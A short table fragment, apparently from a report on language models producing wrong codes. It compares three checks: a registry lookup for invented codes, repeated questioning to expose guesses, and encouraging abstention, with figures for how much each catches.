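| Registry check | Invented codes, as opposed to misplaced ones | Would catch 3–30% of wrong codes |
| Repeated questions | Guessing, as opposed to a stable error | Varying answers expose guesses, but stable errors pass |
| More abstention | The habit of answering without the code | 49 fewer wrong and 2 fewer right answers per 100, in two models that also differ in other ways |
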